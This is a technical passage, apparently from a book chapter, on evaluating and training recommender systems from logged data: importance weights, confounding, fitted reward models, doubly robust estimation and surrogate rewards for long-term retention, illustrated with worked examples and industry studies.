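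An estimate like this can be badly wrong if the old system used information that the estimate leaves out. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) gives an example with two items. The niche item earns a reward of 1 from enthusiasts and 0 from everybody else, while the popular item earns 0.7 from anyone. Suppose that 40% of users are enthusiasts and that the old system could recognise them, so it showed each user the right item 90% of the time. The true average reward would be 0.4 for always showing the niche item and 0.7 for always showing the popular one.

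An engineer who can't tell the users apart has to estimate β from overall frequencies. The niche item made up 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of impressions, and its reward, averaged over all impressions, was 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36. Dividing by 0.42 gives an estimated value of 0.86. This is higher than the estimate for the popular item, which is correct at 0.7, so the engineer picks the wrong policy.

More data doesn't help. Jeunen and London used two million simulated impressions and still got the wrong answer unless the old system chose items nearly at random. They also prove that the weights will pass a standard check, which is that they average 1. In the example, the niche item's weight is 1/0.42 and it appears 42% of the time, so the average is exactly 1. YouTube's estimate is less crude because it uses the user's history, but the same error can arise from any other information that was available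 to the other recommenders and not to the network.

### Why observed does not mean unbiased

Each recorded click shows what one person did with one item on one occasion. Training a policy on clicks requires inferring from them what people would do with items in general, and ordinary engineering decisions can distort that inference even when every click is genuine.

Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommender's owner could in principle record everything that led to each recommendation, but teams routinely discard some of it. Suppose a video app starts to take the time of day into account and learns to show knife videos mainly in the evening, when people click on more of everything. The engineers then decide the feature isn't worth keeping and remove it. The next model trains on the earlier log,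 in which knife videos had an unusually high click rate, and attributes that rate to the videos rather than to the time of day.

In a simulation where engineers dropped a feature from the model, the click rate fell on the first day and recovered the next, once the log no longer reflected that feature. But if the team runs an A/B test of models with and without the feature, and trains both on the combined log, the model without it stays biased throughout the test. Training each model only on its own users' data fixes this but leaves each with a smaller sample. A similar problem arises when one team predicts clicks and another predicts purchases after a click, using different features. Weighting by the old system's exact probabilities would also avoid the bias, because those probabilities already reflect features such as the time of day. This is a good reason to record them when the system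 makes each recommendation, even if nobody has a use for them yet.

Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, find that the usual weighted estimates can be significantly biased when a log combines the old system's preferences with the effect of an item's position on the page. They propose weighting by both the probability of the recommendation and the probability that the log captures the user's response.

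### Session-level REINFORCE in 2026

Matveev and colleagues, most of them at the Russian company AI VK, tested whether a longer correction than YouTube's would help. Their data came from Yambda-5B, a public log of five billion interactions with a music service, and they kept the last week for testing. They used the same reward as in the earlier music example and defined a session as an unbroken run of recommended tracks.

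The log doesn't contain the old system's probabilities, so the team first trained a network to predict that system's choices. The policy started as a copy of this network. Each update then multiplied up to ten ratios, for the current track and those that followed, and capped the product at 0.5.

That cap is very low. Every ratio is 1 at the start, so every weight is at the cap, and because the method also divides by the sum of the weights, training begins as if there were no correction. The weights start to differ only when the new policy becomes less than half as likely as the old one to produce a run of tracks. In practice, the correction mostly reduces the weight of runs that the new policy has already moved away from. It does little to boost tracks that the old system rarely recommended, unlike B's weight of 50 in the two-item example.

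The team compared REINFORCE with two supervised methods that had the same architecture, data and computing budget. One learned to predict the next recommended track, and the other learned only from tracks that users had liked or played to the end. The team estimated each policy's return per session from recorded rewards with importance weights, from a model of user feedback, and with a "doubly robust" estimator that combines the two.

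| Policy | Weighted recorded rewards | Feedback model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next track | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Liked or finished tracks only | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE without weights | 1.2900 | 0.5315 | 0.6130 |
| REINFORCE with weights | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |

REINFORCE with weights ranks first on every estimate. Without the weights, it does worse than imitating the good recommendations, so the correction they provide matters even in this weakened form. Using ten ratios instead of one raised the doubly robust estimate from 0.6250 to 0.6306, a gain of less than 1%.

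The size of the improvement is much less certain. The estimated gain over the best supervised policy is 10% using the weighted rewards, 2% using the doubly robust estimate and 0.2% using the feedback model. The weighted estimate seems the least believable. The old system's average reward was 0.5855 per session, and a policy trained to copy its choices should get about the same, but the weighted estimate for that policy is more than twice as high. Matveev and colleagues attribute this to capped weights and errors in the estimated probabilities.

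The team trained its policy entirely on observed rewards but still needed a learned model of users to evaluate it. This feedback model predicts whether a user will like a track and how much of it they will hear. The team also used it to simulate several possible continuations of a session and recommend the first track of the most promising one. These simulations raised the predicted returns of all the policies, and with enough of them the policy trained on liked or finished tracks slightly overtook REINFORCE. But the same model was used to choose the tracks and to score them, so, as the team acknowledges, the higher returns are not independent evidence of better recommendations. The team has not yet run a live test.

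### Items never shown and responses that are rare

Importance weights can't make up for responses missing from the log, so an item that the old system never showed contributes nothing to the estimate. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) shows that with non-negative rewards, this always makes the new policy look worse than it is. The shortfall equals all the reward the policy would get from recommendations that aren't in the log. It can be enormous, because many large services always show the same list in a given state. If the new policy would show that list only 10% of the time, the estimate leaves out the reward from the other 90%.

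Training has the same limitation. A neural network may give a new video a high probability because it resembles videos that did well, but there are no recorded responses to the new video that could confirm or correct that probability.

Tanaka and colleagues partly avoid the need for randomness in the system by relying on randomness in users' behaviour. They weight each item by the probability that users click on it under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one. If users click on an item 20% of the time at the bottom of the old list and would click on it 48% of the time under the new policy, its weight is 2.4. This works even if the old list never changed, provided that what happens after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. But the item must have appeared somewhere on the old list, and in practice a model has to predict the click probabilities.

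Otherwise the service has to show people something new. Chen and colleagues did this cautiously at YouTube by sampling some recommendations from the policy's more probable videos instead of always showing the top ones. The sampling itself had no detectable effect on watch time. When they served 5% of users this way and trained a model partly on the resulting data, watch time in that group rose by 0.07% compared with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

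Rare responses are a problem even for items that the old system showed often. If the click rates in the two-item example were 0.5% and 0.8% instead of 5% and 8%, detecting the same relative improvement would take about ten times as many impressions. Importance weights make this worse by concentrating the estimate on even fewer events. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) found that, on a shopping dataset, such weights improved click predictions, as scored by a measure that adjusts for exposure, but did not improve predictions of the much rarer purchases. Matveev and colleagues faced the same difficulty because users liked only 1.13% of tracks. Their reward includes listening time, which helps make up for the scarcity of likes.

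## Replacing the observed signal with a fitted model

In the two-item example, most of the variance comes from the clicks themselves, so training has to average many of them before B's 8% click rate becomes clear. A team can do much of this averaging in advance by fitting a reward model to the log and training the policy on the model's predictions instead of the recorded responses. The policy can then learn from far less data if the predictions are accurate, but it also learns any errors the model makes.

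### Fitting a reward model to the log

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average squared error of its predictions over the log:

average of (r − r̂(s, a))²

Suppose that 100 rows of the log have identical inputs and 4 of them contain a click. If the model outputs c for all of them, the average squared error is 0.04 × (1 − c)² + 0.96 × c², which is smallest when c = 0.04. No single row contains a click rate, but minimising the error still pushes the model towards the average response. (For clicks, engineers often use another measure of error, the log loss, which has the same minimum.)

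Users rarely have identical histories, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Pinterest that learned from 700 million video-feed sessions by more than 80 million users. Its inputs are numerical descriptions of the user and the video, the latest recommendations, and the user's responses to them. It outputs separate probabilities that the user will watch the video, watch at least ten seconds of it, save it, hide it or leave. A weighted sum of these probabilities can serve as the reward. Many services already use a model like this to rank items.

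The team then replaces each recorded r in the log with r̂(s, a). The rest of each row, including the importance weight, stays the same, so almost any training method can use the new log. The model doesn't have to predict how the user's state will change, because the log still contains the next state.

### Why the exact average reduces variance

Imagine for now a perfect model, whose output is the exact average response to an item in a given state, r̄(s, a) = E[r | s, a]. One recommendation in the log contributes

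g = w r ∇log π(a|s)

to the policy gradient, where w is the importance weight. Replacing r with r̄ gives ḡ = w r̄ ∇log π(a|s). For a given state and item, w and ∇log π are constants and only r can vary, so the average of g is ḡ. Averaging over all states and items then gives the same expected gradient for both.

By the law of total variance, the variance of any quantity is the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. If each combination of state and item is a group, then

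Var(g) = Var(ḡ) + E[ w² (∇log π(a|s))² Var(r | s, a) ]

for each parameter of the policy. The last term is the noise in users' responses. It can't be negative, and training on r̄ removes it.

If the 50/50 policy in the two-item example collects its own data, the variance of the update is 0.0162 with clicks as the reward and 0.0011 with the true click rates. The true rates would therefore give an equally precise gradient from about a fifteenth as many impressions. With the old system's log and full weights, the same change reduces the variance from 0.50 to 0.04. The remaining variance comes from the rarity of B in the log, because each of its few impressions counts 50 times whatever its reward.

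*Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) tested the same replacement on four simulated robots, with varying amounts of random noise added to the rewards. It compared training on fitted rewards with the better of two standard methods. Measured as a share of that method's lead over random behaviour, the average gain from fitted rewards was 29% at the lowest noise level and 176% at the highest. Without noise, fitted rewards did about 8% worse, because the model had no noise to average out and could only add errors.

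The team also tried replacing rewards with zero at random, which is closer to the problem of rare clicks. The average gain stayed between −5% and 4% when 60% to 80% of the rewards were replaced, then rose to 59% when 90% were replaced and to 105% when 95% were.

### What the state has to contain

A policy that maximises a session's return also learns from rewards that arrive after later recommendations. Replacing those rewards with averages is safe only if the later state contains everything about earlier recommendations that affects the user's response.

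Suppose that the second video in a session is always about knives, and the policy chooses whether the first is about knives or cooking. Users watch 60% of a knife video or 50% of a cooking video in first place. They then watch 60% of the second video if the first was about cooking, but only 20% if they have just seen another knife video. With γ = 0.9, the returns are

knives first: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.78

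cooking first: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04

Now suppose that the state doesn't include the previous video, and that the log contains equal numbers of both kinds of session. The model's best prediction for the second video is then 0.4 in every session. This averages away the effect of the first video on the second, which long-term training is supposed to capture. The returns become 0.96 for knives first and 0.86 for cooking first, so the policy learns to show two knife videos in a row. With the recorded rewards, REINFORCE would have learned the right choice even from the same incomplete state, because the low reward follows the first knife video in the log.

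For this reason, Pinterest's model takes recent items and responses as inputs. The feedback model built by Matveev and colleagues goes further by processing a user's history as alternating tracks and responses, so each prediction can depend on all earlier responses.

Even with a complete state, replacing observed rewards with a model's predictions doesn't always reduce the variance of a whole session's return. Suppose a shopper will buy one kitchen knife, either this week or next week with equal probability. Without discounting, the recorded rewards always add up to 1. If the model replaces this week's reward with 0.5, then correctly predicts 0 for next week if the shopper already has a knife and 1 if not, the total is either 0.5 or 1.5. It still averages 1, but it now varies.

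Romoff and colleagues derive the general condition for a perfect model. Replacing r reduces the variance of the sum r + γV, where V is the value of the next state, if

Var(r) > −2 Cov(r, γV)

In the knife example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.5. More often, a user who enjoys one video also tends to enjoy the next, so the covariance is positive and the condition holds.

A reward model can also be given too much information. Romoff and colleagues consider including the next state in its input, which can help with robots. In a recommender, the next state usually includes the user's response, so the model could copy that response and remove no noise.

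### The cost of estimation error

A real model has an error e(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r̄(s, a), which shifts the expected gradient by

E[ w e(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

If the model overestimates every item in a state by the same amount, the expected policy gradient doesn't change, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias it. Training depends on the differences between the items' predicted rewards. Predicting every click rate 0.02 too high therefore has no effect on what the policy learns. But a model that is right about item A and 0.04 too low about item B would make the policy choose A.

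Suppose the model in the two-item example outputs 0.05 for A, which is correct, and 0.06 for B, whose true rate is 0.08. The average update is then 0.25 × (0.06 − 0.05) = 0.0025 instead of 0.0075. Training still moves towards B, but more slowly.

Exposure bias can easily cause an error like this. In 10,000 impressions, the old system showed B about 100 times and got about 8 clicks. Engineers usually design models not to rely entirely on such small samples. If the model also gives the overall click rate of 5% the weight of 200 impressions, its prediction for B is (8 + 10) / 300 = 0.06. With ten times as much data, the same model would predict 0.075, so more of the same log reduces this particular error.

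A fitted model doesn't help if the old system chose items using information that the model lacks. In the earlier example, the system showed a niche item mostly to enthusiasts. A reward model that couldn't identify the enthusiasts would predict 0.86 for that item, although its true average is 0.4. Estimated importance weights also gave 0.86.

Engineers can try to correct for exposure by giving rarely shown items more weight when they fit the model. *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that such models often produce disappointing recommendations, even compared with unweighted models, and proposes lowering predictions where the model is uncertain.

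Whether a biased model is better than noisy clicks depends on the amount of data. Take an item with a true click rate of 0.04 among a certain group of users. Suppose that when engineers refit the model on new samples, its predictions average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The model's mean squared error is

0.01² + 0.003² = 0.000109

The raw average of n recorded clicks has no bias, so its mean squared error is just its variance:

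0.04 × 0.96 / n = 0.0384/n

The raw average and the model have the same typical error at about 352 impressions. With 100 impressions, the raw average is typically wrong by about 0.020 and the model by 0.010. With 10,000, the raw average is wrong by only 0.002, and the model's error is still 0.010. Nearly all of the model's error is bias, so removing its variance altogether would raise the point where the two errors are equal only to 384 impressions, while halving its bias would raise it to about 1,130.

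In practice, n is hard to determine. A policy trained on raw clicks also generalises from similar users and videos, so its effective n can be much larger than the number of impressions of any one video. The Kuaishou log described earlier has about 322 million ordinary responses to 32 million videos, or ten per video, though it covers only a sample of the app's users. By that count alone, the model would be the better choice for most videos. Clicks become a better choice as a service collects more data, unless the model's bias shrinks too.

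### Stochastic Reward Stabilization

In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Stabilization for Recommender Systems*, Cai, Bao and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the observed signal with a fitted model as a general method for recommenders. They began with an experiment in Virtual Taobao, a public simulator of online shoppers that calculates the probability of a purchase for each recommendation. They trained several methods with this probability as the reward, and then with a random purchase (0 or 1) drawn with the same probability. The methods learned more slowly and ended up with worse policies when the reward was the random purchase.

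That result shows how much damage the noise can do, but not how much of it a reward model can undo, because the comparison replaced the random purchases with their true average, which no real system has.

In the next experiment, the team fitted a reward model to the purchases and trained the policies on the model's predictions. The table lists how many thousand simulated sessions each method needed to reach an average reward of 7 for the fifth time.

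| Method | Recorded purchases | Predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | never | 7.56 |
| URL | 9.43 | 4.87 |
| DDPG | never | 2.94 |
| DRR-att | 3.28 | 1.67 |
| DRN | never | 3.30 |
| DQN-att | 2.07 | 1.62 |

URL improves on REINFORCE. DDPG and DRR-att train a policy and a value function together, while DRN and DQN-att pick items using a value function alone. The predicted rewards roughly halved the training that URL and DRR-att needed. DQN-att gained less, and the 95% confidence intervals for its two figures overlap. The team suggests that methods based on a value function may already be less sensitive to noise.

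URL, DRR-att and DQN-att already use an extra prediction task to learn better numerical descriptions of users and items, so better descriptions alone are unlikely to explain the gains. The experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from training the descriptions differently, though. The team's version of these three methods shares the descriptions between the policy and the reward model, and updates them only through the reward model's training.

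The simulator is also a favourable setting for a reward model. A policy can try any product there without annoying real customers, so the reward model doesn't have to learn from a log in which some products rarely appear.

The team then ran a two-week live test with more than 10 million participants on a service that recommends coupons. DQN-att with predicted rewards increased return visits to the coupon service by 3.16% and payments with coupons by 0.89%. But the comparison group received recommendations from a model that used only the immediate response, so the new system differed both in planning for the long term and in using predicted rewards. Isolating the effect of the choice of reward would have required another group whose long-term policy was trained on recorded purchases.

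### Later evidence from Pinterest

Ben Ayed and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly, in a simulation with 100 users and 100,000 videos. A policy rewarded with the predicted probability of a save improved steadily, while one rewarded with a 0 or a 1 had made no progress after 500,000 samples.

However, the team built the simulator from the same model that supplied the predicted rewards, so the predictions were correct by construction within the simulation, as in Ant Group's first experiment. The 0-or-1 reward may also have been worse than real responses. When the simulator updates a user's history, it records a response only if the predicted probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If the reward followed the same rule, a video with a 30% chance of a save would always have received a reward of 0, whereas real users would have saved it 30% of the time.

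In a live test on 40 million users, the policy that trained on predicted rewards increased saves by 3.69% and views of at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The simulator had predicted increases of 4.8% and 9.1%. The comparison group saw the videos with the highest predicted probability of a save. Both systems relied on predicted saves, so the result is good evidence that planning ahead helped. It also shows that a policy can learn entirely from modelled responses and still do well with real users. But, as at Ant Group, the test did not include a policy trained on recorded responses. By then Kuaishou was using both kinds of reward, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* mentions that its reward model had a practical limit, because the team had the resources to generate and score new recommendations for only 1% of users.

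### Estimating a policy's value with the model alone

So far, the model has only replaced responses to items that users actually saw. It can also predict responses to all the other items, which gives another way to estimate the value of a new policy. The direct method, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, takes each state in the log and averages the model's predictions over the items the new policy might choose:

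V_DM = average over the log of Σₐ π(a|s) r̂(s, a)

For the 50/50 policy, a model that outputs 0.05 and 0.06 gives

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.055

The true value is 0.065. The direct method's estimate uses no importance weights, and no clicks beyond those used to fit the model, so it has no variance in this example. Its bias is the model's average error on the new policy's recommendations, here 0.5 × (−0.02) = −0.01. The old system's click rate was 0.050, so the estimated improvement is only a third of the true improvement.

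A model that accurately predicts engagement with the old system's recommendations could still fail to find better ones, because its average error over the log depends very little on items that the old system rarely showed. Suppose the old system showed one item in 99% of impressions, with a true engagement rate of 0.05, and a second item with a higher rate in the other 1%. A model that predicted 0.05 for both items would have zero error on 99% of impressions, but would predict no improvement from showing the second item more often.

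### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's estimate and uses recorded responses to correct it:

V_DR = average over the log of [ Σₐ π(a|s) r̂(s, a) + w (r − r̂(s, a)) ]

The sum covers all items, while the correction, multiplied by the importance weight w, applies only to the item the user saw. If users click on an item more often than the model predicts, its corrections are positive on average and raise the estimate.

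In the two-item example, the model is right about A, so the corrections for A average zero. For B they average

0.01 × 50 × (0.08 − 0.06) = 0.01

Adding this to 0.055 gives 0.065, the true value. The combined estimate is unbiased although the model is wrong.

But the estimate that uses the model has a variance of 1.86 per impression, only slightly below the 2.01 of the estimate from weighted clicks. A click on B still contributes 50 × (1 − 0.06) = 47 to the correction, compared with 50 without the model. By the law of total variance, the randomness of clicks accounts for 1.85 of the original 2.01, and the other 0.16 comes from which items the old system happened to show. The model reduces the 0.16 to 0.01, but even a perfect model would leave the 1.85. Dudík and colleagues prove that this noise term is the same with or without the model, and that it vanishes only if the response to a given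 item in a given state never varies.

Training on the exact averages removed the click noise completely, but the doubly robust estimator reintroduces it by using the clicks to correct the model.

The estimator gets its name from a second safeguard. If the engineers also have to estimate the old system's probabilities, the combination is unbiased as long as either those probabilities or the reward model are correct. If β̂ is the estimated probability and β the true one, the bias is

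E[ (1 − β/β̂) (r̂ − r̄) ]

with the average taken over the new policy's recommendations. The two errors multiply, so two small errors produce a much smaller one. Suppose that engineers think the old system showed B 1.25% of the time instead of 1%. The weighted clicks then give about 0.057 and the model alone gives 0.055, but the combination gives 0.063.

The model can also make up for part of what capping the weights loses. With a cap of 10, weighted clicks gave only 0.033. In the combined estimate, the cap reduces only the correction to the model, so the result is 0.055 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.057. The table compares all five estimates. "Typical error" is the square root of the mean squared error, assuming the team doesn't refit the model.

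| Estimate | Average | Variance per impression | Typical error, 10,000 impressions | Typical error, 1 million impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted clicks | 0.065 | 2.01 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Weighted clicks, capped at 10 | 0.033 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Model alone | 0.055 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Doubly robust | 0.065 | 1.86 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Doubly robust, capped at 10 | 0.057 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

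With 10,000 impressions, the capped combination is the most accurate, and even the biased model alone is more accurate than both unbiased estimates. With a million, the unbiased estimates are by far the most accurate. The ranking depends on the numbers in the example, but it illustrates why a team shouldn't choose an estimator only because it is unbiased.

Training can use the same correction. For each row of the log, the engineers fill in a reward for every item. Items that the user didn't see receive the model's prediction. The item that the user did see receives

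r̂(s, a) + (r − r̂(s, a)) / β(a|s)

In the two-item example, the model's predictions contribute 0.0025 to the average update and the corrections contribute 0.005, which together give the correct 0.0075. The variance of the update falls only from 0.50 to 0.47.

### When the reward model helps more

The benefit depends on how much of the variation in responses the model can predict. Jeunen (2026), in *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods*, gives a simple formula for data without importance weights. Subtracting suitably scaled predictions from the outcomes leaves a variance of

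Var(r) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance roughly in half, while a correlation of 0.1 removes only 1%.

Clicks are close to the worst case for reducing variance with a fitted model. If the 50/50 policy collected its own data, even the true click rates of 5% and 8% would explain only 0.4% of the variance in clicks. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) notes that in display advertising, where users click about once in a thousand impressions, the doubly robust estimate is very close to the one from importance weights alone.

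Now suppose that the reward is the share of a video that the user watches. It averages 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each, and the model predicts 0.5 and 0.6. These averages and predictions are ten times those in the click example, so the model's relative error is the same. But the variance now falls from 17.9 to 3.3, or by 82% instead of 7%, because individual responses vary much less relative to their average. A model is therefore more useful for estimating watch time than clicks, provided that watch time is fairly predictable.

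Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into logs by choosing a label at random for every example and revealing only whether that label was correct. A simple reward model was badly biased on its own. The doubly robust estimate, which combines a reward model with importance weights, had a lower error than the weights alone, and training on it produced better classifiers on all nine datasets. The correct label for an example hardly ever varies, so these logs contain little of the noise found in clicks, which may partly explain the encouraging results.

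A very simple model is sometimes enough. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* shows that a doubly robust estimator whose model outputs the same number for everything is equivalent to subtracting a baseline. In its experiments, using the best constant gave more accurate estimates than widely used doubly robust methods. In the two-item example, the best baseline reduces the variance about as much as a perfect model would.

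For lists of recommendations, the same correction can apply to each position. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) predicts a reward for every position, then corrects each prediction with weights that adapt to differences in how users respond to the list.

### Items missing from the log

The correction needs recorded responses, so it doesn't work for items the old system never showed. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where a service changes the component that selects candidates and new items become available. The direct method's estimate includes the model's errors on every item, while the doubly robust estimate removes only the errors on old items.

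Suppose a policy devotes 10% of its recommendations to a new video with a true click rate of 0.06, and the model predicts 0.09. Weighted clicks leave the video out, so they underestimate the policy's value by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006. The doubly robust estimate is too high by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. This error is smaller, but it makes the policy look better than it is, and the log contains no responses to the video that could reveal the error.

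The team proposes grouping each new item with similar old ones and using responses to the old items to correct the prediction for the new one. On synthetic and benchmark data, this method had less bias than the standard ones and similar or lower variance. It works if the model makes similar errors on all the items in a group. If the model overrates one new knife video because of a misleading thumbnail, responses to older knife videos won't correct the mistake.

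The doubly robust estimate gets closer to the reward model's prediction alone as a generative recommender proposes more videos that the old system never showed to similar users.

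## Rewarding outcomes that arrive weeks later

If a team wants to reward today's recommendations for keeping people subscribed two months from now, it will have no recorded outcomes with which to correct its reward model until then. The team can wait for the outcome or reward an earlier behaviour that predicts it, called a **surrogate**. It can also predict the outcome and update the prediction as evidence arrives.

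Waiting lets the team train on the outcome it wants, but the policy always learns from old recommendations. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, give the example of a member who plays a few minutes of a show on the first day and takes several weeks to finish it. A policy that waited for such outcomes would be out of date, and especially poor at recommending new titles. The problem is worse for a new service, which has no past outcomes to learn from. Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Horizon Learning*, point out that it would have to use a simple policy, such as choosing items at random, until the first outcomes arrived.

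### Which recommendation earned the return visit

**Attribution** is the problem of deciding how much credit each recommendation deserves for a later outcome.

Suppose better recommendations throughout a month would raise the share of users who stay from 40% to 43%, and each user sees 300 recommendations in that time. An experiment needs about 2,100 users in each of two groups to measure this 3-percentage-point improvement with a standard error of 1.5 points. If every recommendation contributes equally, improving just one raises the share by 0.01 percentage points. Measuring that effect with the same relative precision takes 300² = 90,000 times as many users, or about 190 million per group.

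Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring one recommendation's long-term effect to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on a person's lifetime health. They also describe cases where more data would not settle which recommendation deserves credit. A Spotify user might find a podcast through a search, see it again on the home page a week later and still be listening after two months. The credit could go to the search result, to the home page reminder, or to a playlist that got the user interested in the subject. The search result may have been worth showing only because the reminder followed. Different teams often run the search page, the home page and the playlists, and each team usually trains its system on immediate responses.

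A surrogate is easier to attribute to a recommendation because it happens sooner, with fewer other recommendations in between. But the team has to know that increasing the surrogate will also increase the later outcome.

### How rewarding a surrogate can lower retention

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure blood pressure in a drug trial instead of waiting for heart attacks. The substitution is safe if the drug affects heart attacks only through blood pressure. For a recommender, the equivalent condition is

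P(Y | S, s, a) = P(Y | S, s)

Here s is the user's state, a is the recommended item, S is the surrogate behaviour and Y is the later outcome. For a given state and surrogate, the probability of the outcome must not depend on the item.

In a hypothetical example, a video company wants users to return next month and considers rewarding its recommender for long sessions. The recommender can show a user how-to videos or a series of cliffhangers.

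| | How-to videos | Cliffhangers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have a long session | 30% | 50% |
| Return rate after a long session | 80% | 60% |
| Return rate after a short session | 50% | 40% |
| Return rate overall | 59% | 50% |

The old system assigned 90% of users to how-to videos at random and the rest to cliffhangers. In its log, 77% of users with long sessions returned, compared with 49% of the others. If session length is used as a surrogate for returning, these rates predict that 58% of users shown how-to videos will return and 63% of those shown cliffhangers will. A policy rewarded for long sessions would therefore switch everyone to cliffhangers, and the actual return rate would fall from 58% to 50%.

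The correlation in this log is real, and more data would not change it. The surrogate condition fails because users are less likely to return after a long session of cliffhangers than after a long session of how-to videos. A model that predicted return from both session length and video type would get the right answer, but it would need past outcomes for both types.

A behaviour can also correlate with retention only because the same people do both. Someone with a long train journey may watch longer and return more often whatever the app recommends. Rewarding long sessions would then have no effect on whether that person returns.

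### Google's search for surrogates of visit frequency

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) looks for early signs that people will visit a large recommendation platform more often. The Google team followed 2 million users who rarely visited at the start of a 20-week period. Only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors by the end. In a longer, 40-week log, the median time to make this change was 14 weeks.

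Many behaviours changed along with visit frequency. Among users who became frequent visitors, the share of "high-quality" consumption (items they played most of or spent a long time on) rose from under 20% to 46%. Because a behaviour that rises with visits isn't necessarily an early sign, the team trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict changes in visit frequency from the first four weeks of behaviour.

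Given one user who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score about 69% of the time. Among users who had consumed similar numbers of items, it did so only 57% to 63% of the time, which suggests that the model succeeded partly by identifying users who were already more active. Variety of topics and the time between visits to the home page were consistently among the best predictors, so the team chose them as surrogates. The team argued that a behaviour which predicts the outcome in many different groups is more likely to be a cause. That is plausible, but free time could affect both the behaviour and the outcome in every group.

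The reward for variety multiplies the return R₀ that REINFORCE would otherwise use:

R = R₀ × exp[ m (D_after − D_before) ], where D = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

D is the entropy of the user's topics over two weeks, where pᵢ is the share of items on topic i. It is higher when the user spreads their attention across more topics. D_before leaves out the newest item and D_after includes it. The team set m to 5.

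Suppose a user has watched five cooking videos and five football videos, so D_before is 0.693. A gardening video would raise D to 0.935 and multiply the return by about 3.3, while another cooking video would lower D slightly and multiply the return by 0.98. If the user ignores the gardening video, R₀ is zero and the multiplier has no effect, so the policy gets no bonus for showing unfamiliar topics that nobody watches.

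The reward for home-page visits is simpler:

R = R₀ × (1 + c) if the user returns to the home page within a set time and finds something they watch properly, and R₀ otherwise

The team tried 5, 10 and 20 for c, and 10 worked best. An item therefore receives eleven times its usual return if such a visit follows. The reward shortens the delay but leaves much of the attribution problem unsolved, because everything the user consumed within that time before the visit gets the same boost.

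In live tests, the variety reward significantly increased the platform's main measure of enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visit frequency, and the gains grew during the test. The home-page reward increased visit frequency, mainly among people who had visited rarely. These results are much stronger evidence than the correlations, because the team trained policies on the surrogates and observed what users did. However, the long-term measure in the variety test was itself a proxy, and the home-page surrogate overlaps with its outcome because home-page visits count towards visit frequency.

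### Narrowing the outcome to one podcast

Maystre and colleagues also made attribution easier. Their system predicts the listening habit that a user will form with the recommended show, rather than whether the recommendation will keep the user on Spotify.

An existing model predicts the immediate response, such as whether the user will try the show. The system then works out how each possible response would change a summary of the user's history with that show. A "stickiness" model predicts future listening from the summary. In simplified form, the value of a recommendation is

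Σₑ P(e) × [ V(zₑ) − V(z₀) ]

where e is a level of immediate engagement, zₑ is the user's history with the show after that engagement, z₀ is the history if they ignore the recommendation, and V is the predicted future listening.

Suppose 20% of similar users would try podcast A and listen for two hours each over the next two months, while 10% would try podcast B and listen for six hours each. Average listening per user would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 hours for A and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 hours for B, but a reward for first plays would favour A. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to.

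V is a value function because it adds up future listening. It still depends on the surrogate condition that the history summary contains everything about the recommendation that affects later listening to the show. The predictions also assume that the rest of Spotify keeps recommending as before. This assumption lets one team improve its part of the app without coordinating with all the others, but the predictions could become wrong if another team stopped reminding users of shows they had tried.

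In one A/B test, the method increased listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among affected users. This increase could have replaced other listening, but a larger test found significant improvements across the whole app. In offline experiments, predicting habits with single shows reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general method.

### Updating a prediction as evidence arrives

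A stickiness model needs a log of past listening, which a newly released show lacks. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed Impatient Bandits for this case. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, so it has to divide recommendations between shows that already look good and shows with little data. Impatient Bandits starts with a probability distribution for each show's eventual success, then uses a Bayesian filter to keep updating it with early behaviour and whatever part of the long-term outcome has arrived.

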